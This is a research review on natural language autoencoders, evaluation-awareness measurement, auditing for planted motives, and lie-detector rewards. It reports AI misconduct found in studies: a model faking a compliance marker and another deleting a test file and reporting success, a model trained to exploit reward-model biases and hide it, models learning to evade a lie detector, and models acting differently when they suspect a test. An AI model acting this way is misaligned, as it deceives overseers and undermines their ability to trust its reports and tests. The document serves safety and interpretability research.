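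Many details in these descriptions are false. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that had just read that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was giving someone's real name, but it offered three wrong ones: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

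### How a natural language autoencoder works

An NLA has two parts, and both start as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* turns an activation into text. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token. A model normally converts each token into a vector before processing it, but the researchers replace the placeholder's vector with the activation. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages.

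The *reconstructor* turns the description back into an activation. It keeps only the layers up to the one the original activation came from. It reads the description without access to that activation or the text that produced it. A fitted formula then converts the reconstructor's own activation at the last token into a guess at the original.

Training minimises the average squared distance between the original activation h and the guess:

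L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here V(h) is the verbaliser's description of h, and R is the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE), where h̄ is the average activation:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

An FVE of 0 is what the reconstructor would get by always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with a *warm start* based on summaries. They cut texts off at random points and recorded the activation at the last token. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read each shortened text and list the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor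 to produce the activations from the summaries. After this training, the FVE was about 0.3 to 0.4.

The two parts then trained together. Reinforcement learning rewarded the verbaliser for descriptions that led to a close reconstruction, while the reconstructor learned from the same descriptions. This raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for moving too far from the warm-start style helped keep the text readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

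This objective doesn't reward truth. A false claim lowers the verbaliser's reward only if it moves the reconstruction further from h, and raises the reward if it moves the reconstruction closer. The warm start doesn't add an incentive for truth either, because Claude wrote the summaries without seeing the activations and was guessing what a model might be thinking at that point in the text.

### Themes and details

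Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts to find out which claims are true. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the claims about each text and checked them. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. For example, the description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Unlike the "apple" guesses about injected concepts, most of the false details were related to the right answer.

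Claims that recurred across tokens were also more often true. The researchers described the last ten tokens of each text separately and counted how many of the earlier descriptions contained each claim from the final one. They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

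Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading descriptions for their themes, giving more weight to details that recur across several tokens, and checking any conclusion with another method. Recurrence is weaker evidence than it may appear, because neighbouring activations come from almost the same text and can lead to the same mistake. This advice is based on claims about the text, which an overseer can check by reading it. Nobody knows whether it works for claims about the model's plans or beliefs, which reading the text can't confirm.

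Descriptions that are mostly wrong can still be informative. Lek and colleagues gave a judge model only the description of an activation and asked it to pick the true continuation of the text from ten options. With Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the judge was right 98.0% of the time, although 92.6% of the claims in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text. Knowing the topic may have been enough to rule out most of the wrong options.

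Lek and colleagues also used a harder test, with pairs of texts such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They asked the judge who lent the book, giving it either the right description or the other text's description. After the warm start, the judge was typically two to three times as confident in the correct answer when it had the right description. A few hundred steps of joint training raised this to between three and eleven times. The descriptions therefore contain some detail beyond the topic, but a reader can't easily tell which details are true.

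### Identifying an activation without describing it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to pick out the activation. They imagine a description with two claims, that the state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the claim about the words. Changing the second claim to say that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as much as the new wording changed the reconstruction. Similarly, a guest looking for "the man by the window who works at the bank" can find him even if he is a teacher.

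Šekrst and Geld also reinterpret the deletion experiment, in which false claims related to the text mattered more to the reconstruction than unrelated false claims. They argue that this result is expected if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text's subject. True claims would then matter most simply because they are closest.

Some evidence suggests that descriptions capture states that affect the model's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, the description indicated that the next line would end in "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, adjusted the related words, passed both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that the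 state influences the output, but point out that the evidence for this came from the steering experiment, not the reconstruction score. An overseer can run similar experiments on ordinary behaviour, but nobody knows the right answer for a hidden aim unless researchers planted it.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026; October draft) tested whether a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B could be used to distinguish true descriptions from false ones. It passed each candidate description through the reconstructor and measured how close the result was to the real activation. This test favours the NLA because it uses the real activation, which a human overseer cannot access. The table shows how often the NLA's original description gave a closer reconstruction than an alternative.

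| Alternative description | Original came closer |
|---|---|
| From a different conversation | 320 of 320 comparisons |
| Same text with one claim made false | 60.2% |
| Same text with one word swapped mechanically | 48.0% to 50.9% |

The descriptions identified their activations perfectly but hardly distinguished true claims from false ones. The 60.2% result for distinguishing claims comes from only 35 conversations and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. Its 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, so it is not clearly above chance.

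For one conversation, Denamganaï made a false version of the description by changing "trademark" to "copyright" in the claim that the user was asking about trademark compliance, and left the rest unchanged. On average, such a change moved the reconstruction only 0.06 degrees further from the activation, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim moved it 1.78 degrees further, about thirty times as much.

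Denamganaï tested one NLA, at one position in each conversation. All of the false claims were about the conversation itself, so a reader could have checked them against the transcript. The test therefore provides no direct evidence about claims on a model's plans or intentions, which matter more for oversight.

He also assumed that the original descriptions were true, which seems doubtful because Lek and colleagues found many false claims in descriptions from a released NLA for the same model. Some of his comparisons may have been between two false claims, so his result may understate how well an NLA can distinguish true claims from false ones.

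*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found a similar weakness by changing 1,517 specific claims one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. This is probably an underestimate, because in a related check the reconstruction revealed a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The paper also found a likely reason for the false details. Probes recovered specific facts from the activations only about a third as well as they recovered the general topic, and a verbaliser has to invent any name it writes that the activation doesn't contain.

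### Private codes and copied text

A false word can help the reconstruction if an NLA's verbaliser and reconstructor have learned to use it as a code for something else. For instance, a verbaliser might write "silver" whenever a price is high, whether or not the text mentions silver. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard training runs on small models. The runs used invented stories and market scenes whose true content he knew. Changing the coded words affected the reconstruction in 53% to 89% of cases, but in only 8% to 23% when he substituted a separately trained reconstructor.

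NLAs for larger models show little sign of such codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the passages in their descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. Denamganaï had another model reword the descriptions. The typical rewording moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as swapping in a description from another conversation did. But about 5% of the rewordings moved it more than 25% as far, and these could not be identified from their text.

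A verbaliser can also score well by copying or summarising the text the model has just read, which is known as *text inversion*. An overseer who already has the transcript would learn nothing from such a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions sometimes quote the text but are too short to reproduce all of it. Denamganaï also cites work by Audrey Anurin, who concluded that much of the reconstruction quality comes from common-sense summaries of the prompt.

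In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) made copying easier by giving a verbaliser the activations of 12 consecutive tokens. The verbaliser's descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for a standard NLA. A reconstructor given only those 12 tokens reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA. A high FVE is therefore possible without any description of the model's internal state.

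However, *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that copying from the prompt can't explain. The models in the study were each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. All of them received the same prompts, which contained none of the three words. Descriptions named the model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions, and another model's secret word at no more than 2.8%.

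When one of these words appears at a given position, the odds that it is the model's secret therefore rise at least fourfold. The verbalisers had trained only on the original models, which had no secret, so the information must have come from the activations. But a word that a model repeatedly hints at is probably easier to find than a passing intention.

Describing every token takes a lot of computation, because each description is about 130 tokens long. Torrielli and colleagues trained a simple model to choose which tokens to describe, using only the layout of the conversation. On three of their four datasets, describing only the 5% of tokens it ranked highest found a relevant description 95.8% as often as describing every token.

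Descriptions can also reveal things that a model recognises but doesn't report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. It was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text, with almost every wording of the questions. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when both read only the text, so an overseer could often get the same information by giving the transcript to a stronger model.

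Predicting behaviour seems to be harder. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which Adam Karvonen and colleagues tried to predict whether changing the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several tools that read activations, including NLAs, gave no improvement over using the transcript alone.

### Whether training makes descriptions less accurate

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three small open models and found that confabulation rose with the FVE, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. Much of the disagreement comes from what Lek and colleagues included in their measure of confabulation:

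I = ½ (R / R₀ + D / D₀)

R is the share of claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support. D is the number of writing defects per description, such as unclear or repetitive sentences. R₀ and D₀ are the values of R and D after the warm start. If R rises from 70% to 80% and D rises from 0.6 to 1.5, roughly the changes that Lek and colleagues report, the index rises from 1 to 1.82. It would reach 1.75 even if R stayed at 70%, so most of the increase is due to worse writing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that writing quality declined steadily.

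The studies also differ in what counts as an error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for claims that were verifiably false, while Lek and colleagues also counted claims that the text didn't support. By the second standard, a description that correctly revealed the plan to rhyme with "rabbit" could count as confabulation, because the word hadn't appeared in the text yet.

These differences don't fully explain the disagreement. In Lek and colleagues' reruns, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims itself rose by up to 11 percentage points. Denamganaï reports that Michael Zhang and Alex Turner also tested Qwen2.5-7B, one of the three models that Lek and colleagues used, and found that the share of an NLA's claims that a judge model rated plausible fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training. False claims may therefore really become more common during training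 in small models, while remaining about as common in the larger Claude models. Neither Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nor Lek and colleagues found that better reconstruction made the claims more accurate, so a high FVE is no reason to trust the details.

Zhang and Turner also warm-started one NLA on implausible summaries. Its FVE was almost the same as the standard NLA's (0.68 against 0.70), but the judge rated only 0.7% of its claims plausible. This is direct evidence that descriptions of very different quality can satisfy the objective almost equally well.

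### Attempts to reduce false claims

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reconstructor's task, which is to guess a single activation. A description therefore improves the score only by changing the average of the activations that fit it. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, east, south or west. A description that narrows this to east or west is informative, but the average of those two directions is zero, the same as the average of all four, so the best guess doesn't improve.

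Their method, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation:

x = a·h + b·ε, with a² + b² = 1

Here ε is random noise, and a and b set how much of the activation remains. If the noisy copy could have come from either north or east, the description improves the guess by ruling out north. The verbaliser's reward is based on the sum of the remaining errors over many noise levels, so a description that reduces the error at any level gets a higher reward. The table gives the share of claims that the text contradicted or didn't support.

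| Model | Anthropic's released NLA | Rerun of Anthropic's method | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | not tested | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions had fewer writing defects than those from the reruns and were about as useful for answering questions about the text and predicting the model's behaviour. Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between the training runs may explain some of the improvement. Most of the descriptions' claims still lacked support, and the new reward doesn't require claims to be true either.

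Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy directly, using a judge model to compare each description's claims with the text and with sampled continuations of it. Applying this reward throughout training made false claims rarer, but mainly because the descriptions became vague. For a notice about a Korean-language event that offered Cornell gift cards as a prize, the standard NLA wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola, while the NLA trained with the accuracy reward mentioned only a "university setting".

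Adding the reward for 50 steps at the end of training made the claims substantially more accurate without making them much vaguer. But the judge ignored claims about the model's inner state because it couldn't check them. Those claims will become more accurate only if the improvement generalizes from the claims the judge could check. Perez and Long hope for the same kind of generalization in self-reports.

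The same study found that longer training can make an NLA worse for some kinds of audit. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs for 500 steps. Scores on all their tests rose sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions kept improving at revealing secret words and injected concepts, but got worse at revealing a book's historical period or how the model had solved a mathematics problem, even though the reconstruction was still improving.

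Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information useful for reconstruction displaces information useful to an auditor. A description has limited space, and the training objective does not reward keeping the information an auditor would find more useful. A developer should therefore decide when to stop training by testing the NLA on tasks like the intended audit, since relying on the FVE would lead them to continue.

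Dingeto first tried rewarding a verbaliser for claims that affected the reconstruction. The score rose because the verbaliser packed its claims into sentences differently, but the claims themselves did not improve on a separate check. He then changed the model under study, using a method called *decodability supervision*. During training, small linear classifiers predict chosen content from the model's activations, such as whether a particular word appeared in the text. Their errors add to the model's training loss, which pushes the model to keep that content readable.

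After this training, new probes on Pythia-160M, a very small language model, recovered 64 chosen words with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without it. The model's ability to predict text declined little, if at all. A newly trained verbaliser almost never stated the chosen content correctly without the training, and still did so only 44% to 46% of the time with it.

The probes were more useful for checking descriptions than for improving them. A separately fitted probe ranked the verbaliser's true claims above its false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the training. Dingeto had an adversary edit the descriptions so that they stated falsehoods but the activations could still be reconstructed well from them, which removed about 87% of the penalty for lying. On these edited descriptions, the probe's AUROC was 0.95, but only 0.51 without decodability supervision.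 The check covers only content that the developer chose in advance and could label, and an overseer with a good probe for that content could also use it to read the content directly from the activations.

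## Measuring whether a model suspects it is being tested

Developers run safety tests to learn how a model will behave in ordinary use. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere, leading the developer to overestimate its safety. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. They usually measure it by having another model search the reasoning trace for remarks about being tested, but a model can suspect it is being tested without mentioning it.

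*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an AISI comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When AISI asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5%. But Opus 4.5 mentioned a test without being asked in 11.0% of cases and Opus 4.6 in only 2.3%, so an overseer who read only the traces would have thought the newer model less suspicious.

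There is no ground truth for what a model suspected in a given conversation. Asking the model afterwards doesn't provide it, because the question may create a suspicion that wasn't there before. Knowing the source of the prompt doesn't provide it either, because a model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request, and real users sometimes send prompts that look like tests.

### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

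The evidence is mixed on how much suspecting a test affects a model's answers. Donnelly and colleagues cite studies in which models that mentioned a test scored as safer. They also cite a study by Amelie Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing such remarks had at most a small effect on open models' answers.

Anthropic tested the effect on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview by steering it away from three directions. One came from comparing prompts in which an agent recognises a test with prompts in which it doesn't, and the other two concerned monitoring and behaving differently when watched. The steered model remarked on tests less often and misbehaved moderately more, mainly by helping more with harmful requests, while deception hardly changed. It still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 without steering.

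In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes two explanations Anthropic gave for a similar result with that model. The first is that the tests may understate how often the model would help with misuse in real use. The second is that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, including in real requests. In that case, steering removes a safeguard the model would normally have.

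### Fifty descriptions per transcript

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured unspoken suspicion in Opus 4.6 with an NLA, which produces written descriptions of activations that contain many false details. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But an NLA description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

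For each transcript, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses, leaving out tool calls, and had the NLA describe the activation at each. A grader model then judged whether each description showed awareness of a test. If it flagged any of the 50, the researchers counted the transcript as showing awareness.

The grader had to distinguish references to a test from mentions of a task's subject or format. It counted "Consistent with swebench task format", which names a coding benchmark, as a reference to a test, but did not count a mention of an Indian chemistry exam. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

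### Three checks without an answer key

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not observe the model's suspicion directly, so they changed conditions that should raise or lower it and checked whether the measurement rose or fell accordingly.

They first compared 16 evaluations with ordinary use. The grader flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this 4% as a rough noise floor. The grader flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions in coding, 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% for real conversations on claude.ai.

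The second check used steering vectors, which the researchers computed by subtracting activations on a control prompt from activations on a matched prompt saying that the model was being tested. Adding the vectors raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting them lowered it. This also worked on sets of exam-style questions where the model never mentioned a test.

For the third check, Claude rewrote the user prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. One chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness was equal or lower on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

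The first and third checks share a weakness, because they change the text along with the model's likely suspicion. NLA descriptions partly repeat the text, so a benchmark question could produce a description that mentions the benchmark even if the model has drawn no conclusion about who is asking. The two flagged Claude Code transcripts may be errors of this kind. Steering avoids this problem by leaving the prompt unchanged, but it may just add the idea of a test to the activations, which the NLA then describes. The agreement between the checks is good evidence that the measurement tracks something related to suspicion, but it doesn't establish whether the model believes it is being tested or only represents the text as test-like.

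### Why the figure is not a probability

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the measurement only to compare evaluations or conditions, and they call the any-of-50 rule arbitrary. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

The rule turns small error rates into large ones. If the grader flags each description with probability p, and the flags are independent, the chance that it flags the transcript is

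1 − (1 − p)^50

| Share of descriptions flagged | Share of transcripts flagged |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 0.08% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 39% |
| 3% | 78% |

The 97% agreement with human readers is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on whole transcripts. If the other 3% were all false alarms, and false alarms were just as common in ordinary use, about 78% of ordinary transcripts would be flagged. The actual rate was 4% or less, so false alarms on ordinary text must be much rarer than 3%, or concentrated in a few transcripts.

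The result also depends on the number of tokens described. If each description has a 0.1% chance of being flagged, about 5% of transcripts will be flagged with 50 descriptions each, and about 18% with 200. An overseer comparing two versions of a test has to use the same number of descriptions per transcript for both. Recording how many of the 50 descriptions were flagged would also help, since the rule treats a transcript with one flag the same as a transcript with 40.

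The noise floor is uncertain because two flags in 50 transcripts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation at 6% is therefore not clearly above the noise floor. If an evaluation also had 50 transcripts, a rate of 16% would mean 8 flags against 2, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 9% of the time. A rate of 26% would mean 13 flags against 2, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. The rate for claude.ai is lower, but ordinary chat is a poor comparison for a coding test.

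The measurement can also underestimate awareness. On the blackmail test, it detected awareness less often than the model expressed it in words. One reason is that the model may mention its suspicion only briefly in a response thousands of tokens long. If a 4,000-token response contains a 40-token remark about a test, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss the remark about 60% of the time. Sampling more tokens might not have solved the problem, though, because even the descriptions of tokens next to such remarks showed no awareness.

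Asking the model afterwards whether it suspected a test takes much less compute than generating NLA descriptions of its activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still prefer the descriptions, because a model asked afterwards might lie or might combine clues that it hadn't put together while answering. They speculate that an NLA adds fewer inferences of its own because it works from one activation at a time.

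### A model that marks its own suspicion

Donnelly and colleagues tried to create the missing ground truth about when a model believes it is being tested. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training removed most remarks about tests from its reasoning but kept the symbol in its answers. When the system prompt stated that the conversation was not an evaluation, the model used the symbol less than 1% of the time.

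The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They built all the detectors on the original model, so none could rely on the symbol's new meaning. The *Jacobian lens*, like a logit lens, turns activations into word probabilities. An *activation oracle* is a model trained to answer questions about an activation. The table shows results for the best version of each method, using activations from just before the model began its reasoning.

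| Detector | Median AUROC on four datasets | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.661 | 0.512 | 0.850 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.717 | 0.516 | 0.821 |
| Activation oracle | 0.632 | 0.517 | 0.716 |

Each method performed close to chance on at least one dataset. The probe's highest score is also suspect, because it comes from a dataset where the first word of the prompt was almost enough to identify the answer.

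Another of their results weakens the evidence from Anthropic's steering check. On EvalAwareBench, a dataset for studying evaluation awareness, steering along one direction raised use of the symbol from 11.7% to 56.4%, and steering the opposite way cut it to 0.2%. Yet a probe based on the same direction had an AUROC of 0.494, which is about chance. Steering along a direction can therefore control a state even if the direction can't be used to detect when that state arises naturally. Similarly, an NLA that responds to a suspicion planted by steering might miss one that arises naturally.

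The symbol is an imperfect ground truth for whether the model suspects a test. The model used it on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but on only 5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. The model mostly uses it on questions that look like exams, while a developer running safety tests would worry more about the model suspecting that a temptation to misbehave was staged. Donnelly and colleagues didn't test NLAs.

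Probes seem to do better at telling test prompts from ordinary ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.7 in every model studied, and random probes did not separate the prompts as well. But a probe can do this by recognising the kind of text, even if the model does not suspect it is being tested.

### Measurements on later models

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used one description per turn, taken at the colon after "Assistant", where the model often stores information about its upcoming reply. Using only one avoids the inflation from the any-of-50 rule. The transcripts came from simulated audits, and Anthropic removed any whose scenario or system prompt mentioned evaluation or monitoring.

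Awareness of a test appeared in 7.6% of the audit turns, usually unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In ordinary Claude Code use, 7 of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) showed unspoken awareness. This baseline is much more reliable than 2 of 50, although Anthropic warns that false readings could be more common in real conversations with higher stakes.

The measured rate depends on the unit counted. About 29% of conversations contained some unspoken awareness of being tested, as did a majority of complete investigations. Anthropic thinks this is partly because some investigations ended with an open discussion of the test.

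Anthropic also built a probe from prompts that described the same situation with and without presenting it as a test. The probe was noisy and correlated only weakly with the NLA descriptions, so an overseer could not substitute one for the other. Anthropic trusted the readings more when both methods flagged a transcript. In one such transcript, the model played a shopping assistant on a darknet market and refused to help buy enriched uranium. In its reasoning, the model treated the danger as real, but the NLA descriptions mentioned a safety evaluation. Agreement between the two methods is strong evidence if they make different errors, but both may respond to scenarios that merely look staged.

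Spoken suspicion has not simply declined in newer models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did.

### Finding a planted motive

Descriptions can also suggest explanations for a model's behaviour, which auditors can check in other ways. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had given a hidden motive. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of *reward models*, the models that score answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal this.

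An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could question this model and use various tools. A run succeeded only if the agent discovered that the model knew its odd habits exploited biases in reward models. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs, according to Anthropic, while agents without one succeeded in less than 3%, even with other tools for reading activations. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions that linked the habit to known reward-model biases.

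The researchers could check these answers because they knew the planted motive. Evidence from *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations down into features, partly supported the descriptions. Jack Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found a feature for reward-model bias at the layer the NLA read, but none at later layers. Descriptions from an NLA trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models either. The sparse autoencoder available to the agents was less useful because it revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the motive that connected them.

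The NLA's own training data did not include the invented study, but both of its parts began as copies of the audited model, which had already learned about the study. Some descriptions might therefore have come from the verbaliser's earlier training instead of the activation. An auditor would still learn something true about the model, but not necessarily that the motive was active when the model wrote the recipe.

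A success rate of 12% is low for a single audit. If runs were independent, ten runs would have a 72% chance of at least one success, but the auditor would have to work out which of the ten reports was right.

Researchers can settle such a question by examining the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

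### Unspoken reasoning about a grader

Anthropic's audit of Mythos Preview produced leads that were harder to confirm. In one training task, the instructions forbade macros. The model used them anyway and put an unused variable, No_macro_used=True, at the top of its script. It wrote nothing about grading, but NLA descriptions at that variable referred to it as a "compliance marker" for possible checkers and as a trick. The false variable is visible in the script, so the evidence of misconduct doesn't depend on the NLA descriptions, which add only a likely reason for it.

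In another task, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. Descriptions referred to grading at about 10% of tokens. Sparse autoencoder features confirmed part of this account. A feature for knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion, but no feature for awareness of a grader appeared.

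Anthropic is inclined to trust the descriptions because they mentioned grading so often, and suspects its sparse autoencoders hadn't learned the relevant feature. But according to the system prompt, most of the model's reward came from passing the tests, so descriptions based on the prompt could also mention grading many times. Anthropic also didn't test whether thoughts about a grader affected what the model did in either case.

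Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did run such a test on Opus 4.6 in a much simpler setting. They asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then steered the model as in the "rabbit" experiment, this time changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description. This made the model give odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did, which suggests the description captured something that influenced the choice. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

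Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that awareness of a grader increased during training and was lower in deployment. Steering Mythos 5 against this awareness changed how it communicated in coding tasks, so the model's representation of a grader affects at least some of its behaviour.

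## Probes and lie detectors as training rewards

If a developer keeps every indicator out of the reward, training can only use what people or other models can check in the output, and some outputs are expensive to check. A long answer about medicine or law may contain 60 factual claims that someone would have to look up. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) estimates that grading 300 steps of one training run with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search would have cost about $344,000. The paper's probes graded the same steps for about $3,800.

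A probe can be wrong fairly often and still be useful as a training reward, because random errors largely cancel out over thousands of answers. Systematic errors are more dangerous, as with the invented misconduct probe. Experiments have produced both honest models and models whose lies the detector missed, depending on how the researchers set up the training.

### Labellers with a lie detector

Developers often train models on the preferences of human labellers, who may prefer a pleasing lie if they don't know it is false. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied adding a lie detector to this process. Low-cost labellers compare pairs of answers, and an expert reviews any answer the detector flags and marks it down if it is a lie.

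Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, the system prompt tells an app's assistant that a fault led it to recommend unsuitable content to children. The company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and one answer admits the incident while the other denies it. They trained the detector, a linear probe on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on 5% of the examples.

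The simulated labellers gave 2 points to a lie that the detector missed, 1 point to a truthful answer, and −1 to a lie that the detector flagged. Under the formula that turns these points into choices, they prefer a missed lie to the truth 73% of the time and a flagged lie to the truth 12% of the time, although the paper gives the second figure as 5%.

Having experts check answers at random works badly when lies are rare. Suppose 10% of 120,000 answers are lies. Experts read 3,000 answers to find 300 lies, and the developer uses these to train a detector that catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of truthful answers. The experts then review the 15,000 answers it flags. The average lie scores 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4 points, which is less than a truthful answer scores. If the experts instead spent the same 18,000 reviews on random answers, they would catch only 15% of the lies, and the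 average lie would score 1.55 points, more than a truthful answer.

### Honest models and undetected lies

That calculation assumes that the detector catches the trained model's lies as often as it catches those in the dataset. Whether this was true depended heavily on the training method. Cundy and Gleave compared direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the fixed set of answer pairs, with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which learns from new answers the model writes during training. In GRPO, the model writes eight answers to each question, and a reward model trained on the labellers' choices scores them. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

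GPT-4o judged how many of the trained models' answers were deceptive.

| Training | Share of lies in the dataset that the detector caught | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | – | 22% |
| Fresh answers (GRPO) | 95% | 8% |
| Fresh answers (GRPO) | 57% | 93% |
| Fixed pairs (DPO) | 82% | 15% |

GRPO models gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time when trained with detectors that caught less than about 70% of lies, and the detector used in training missed nearly all of those answers. DPO models gave deceptive answers less than 25% of the time with any realistic detector.

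The average reward for lying can't explain the 93%. If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average lie earns

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

A lie earns more on average than the 1 point for a truthful answer only if t, the share of lies the detector catches, is below one third. At 57%, the average lie in the dataset earned 0.29 points. The GRPO model earned more by lying because its lies were mostly of the kind the detector missed. When a model writes eight answers to the same question, some lies score higher than others, and training reinforces whatever wording the higher-scoring lies share. A DPO model trains on only one fixed pair of answers per question. Its rate of lying rose gradually as the labellers came to prefer more lies, which suggests that it learned little about which lies the detector missed.

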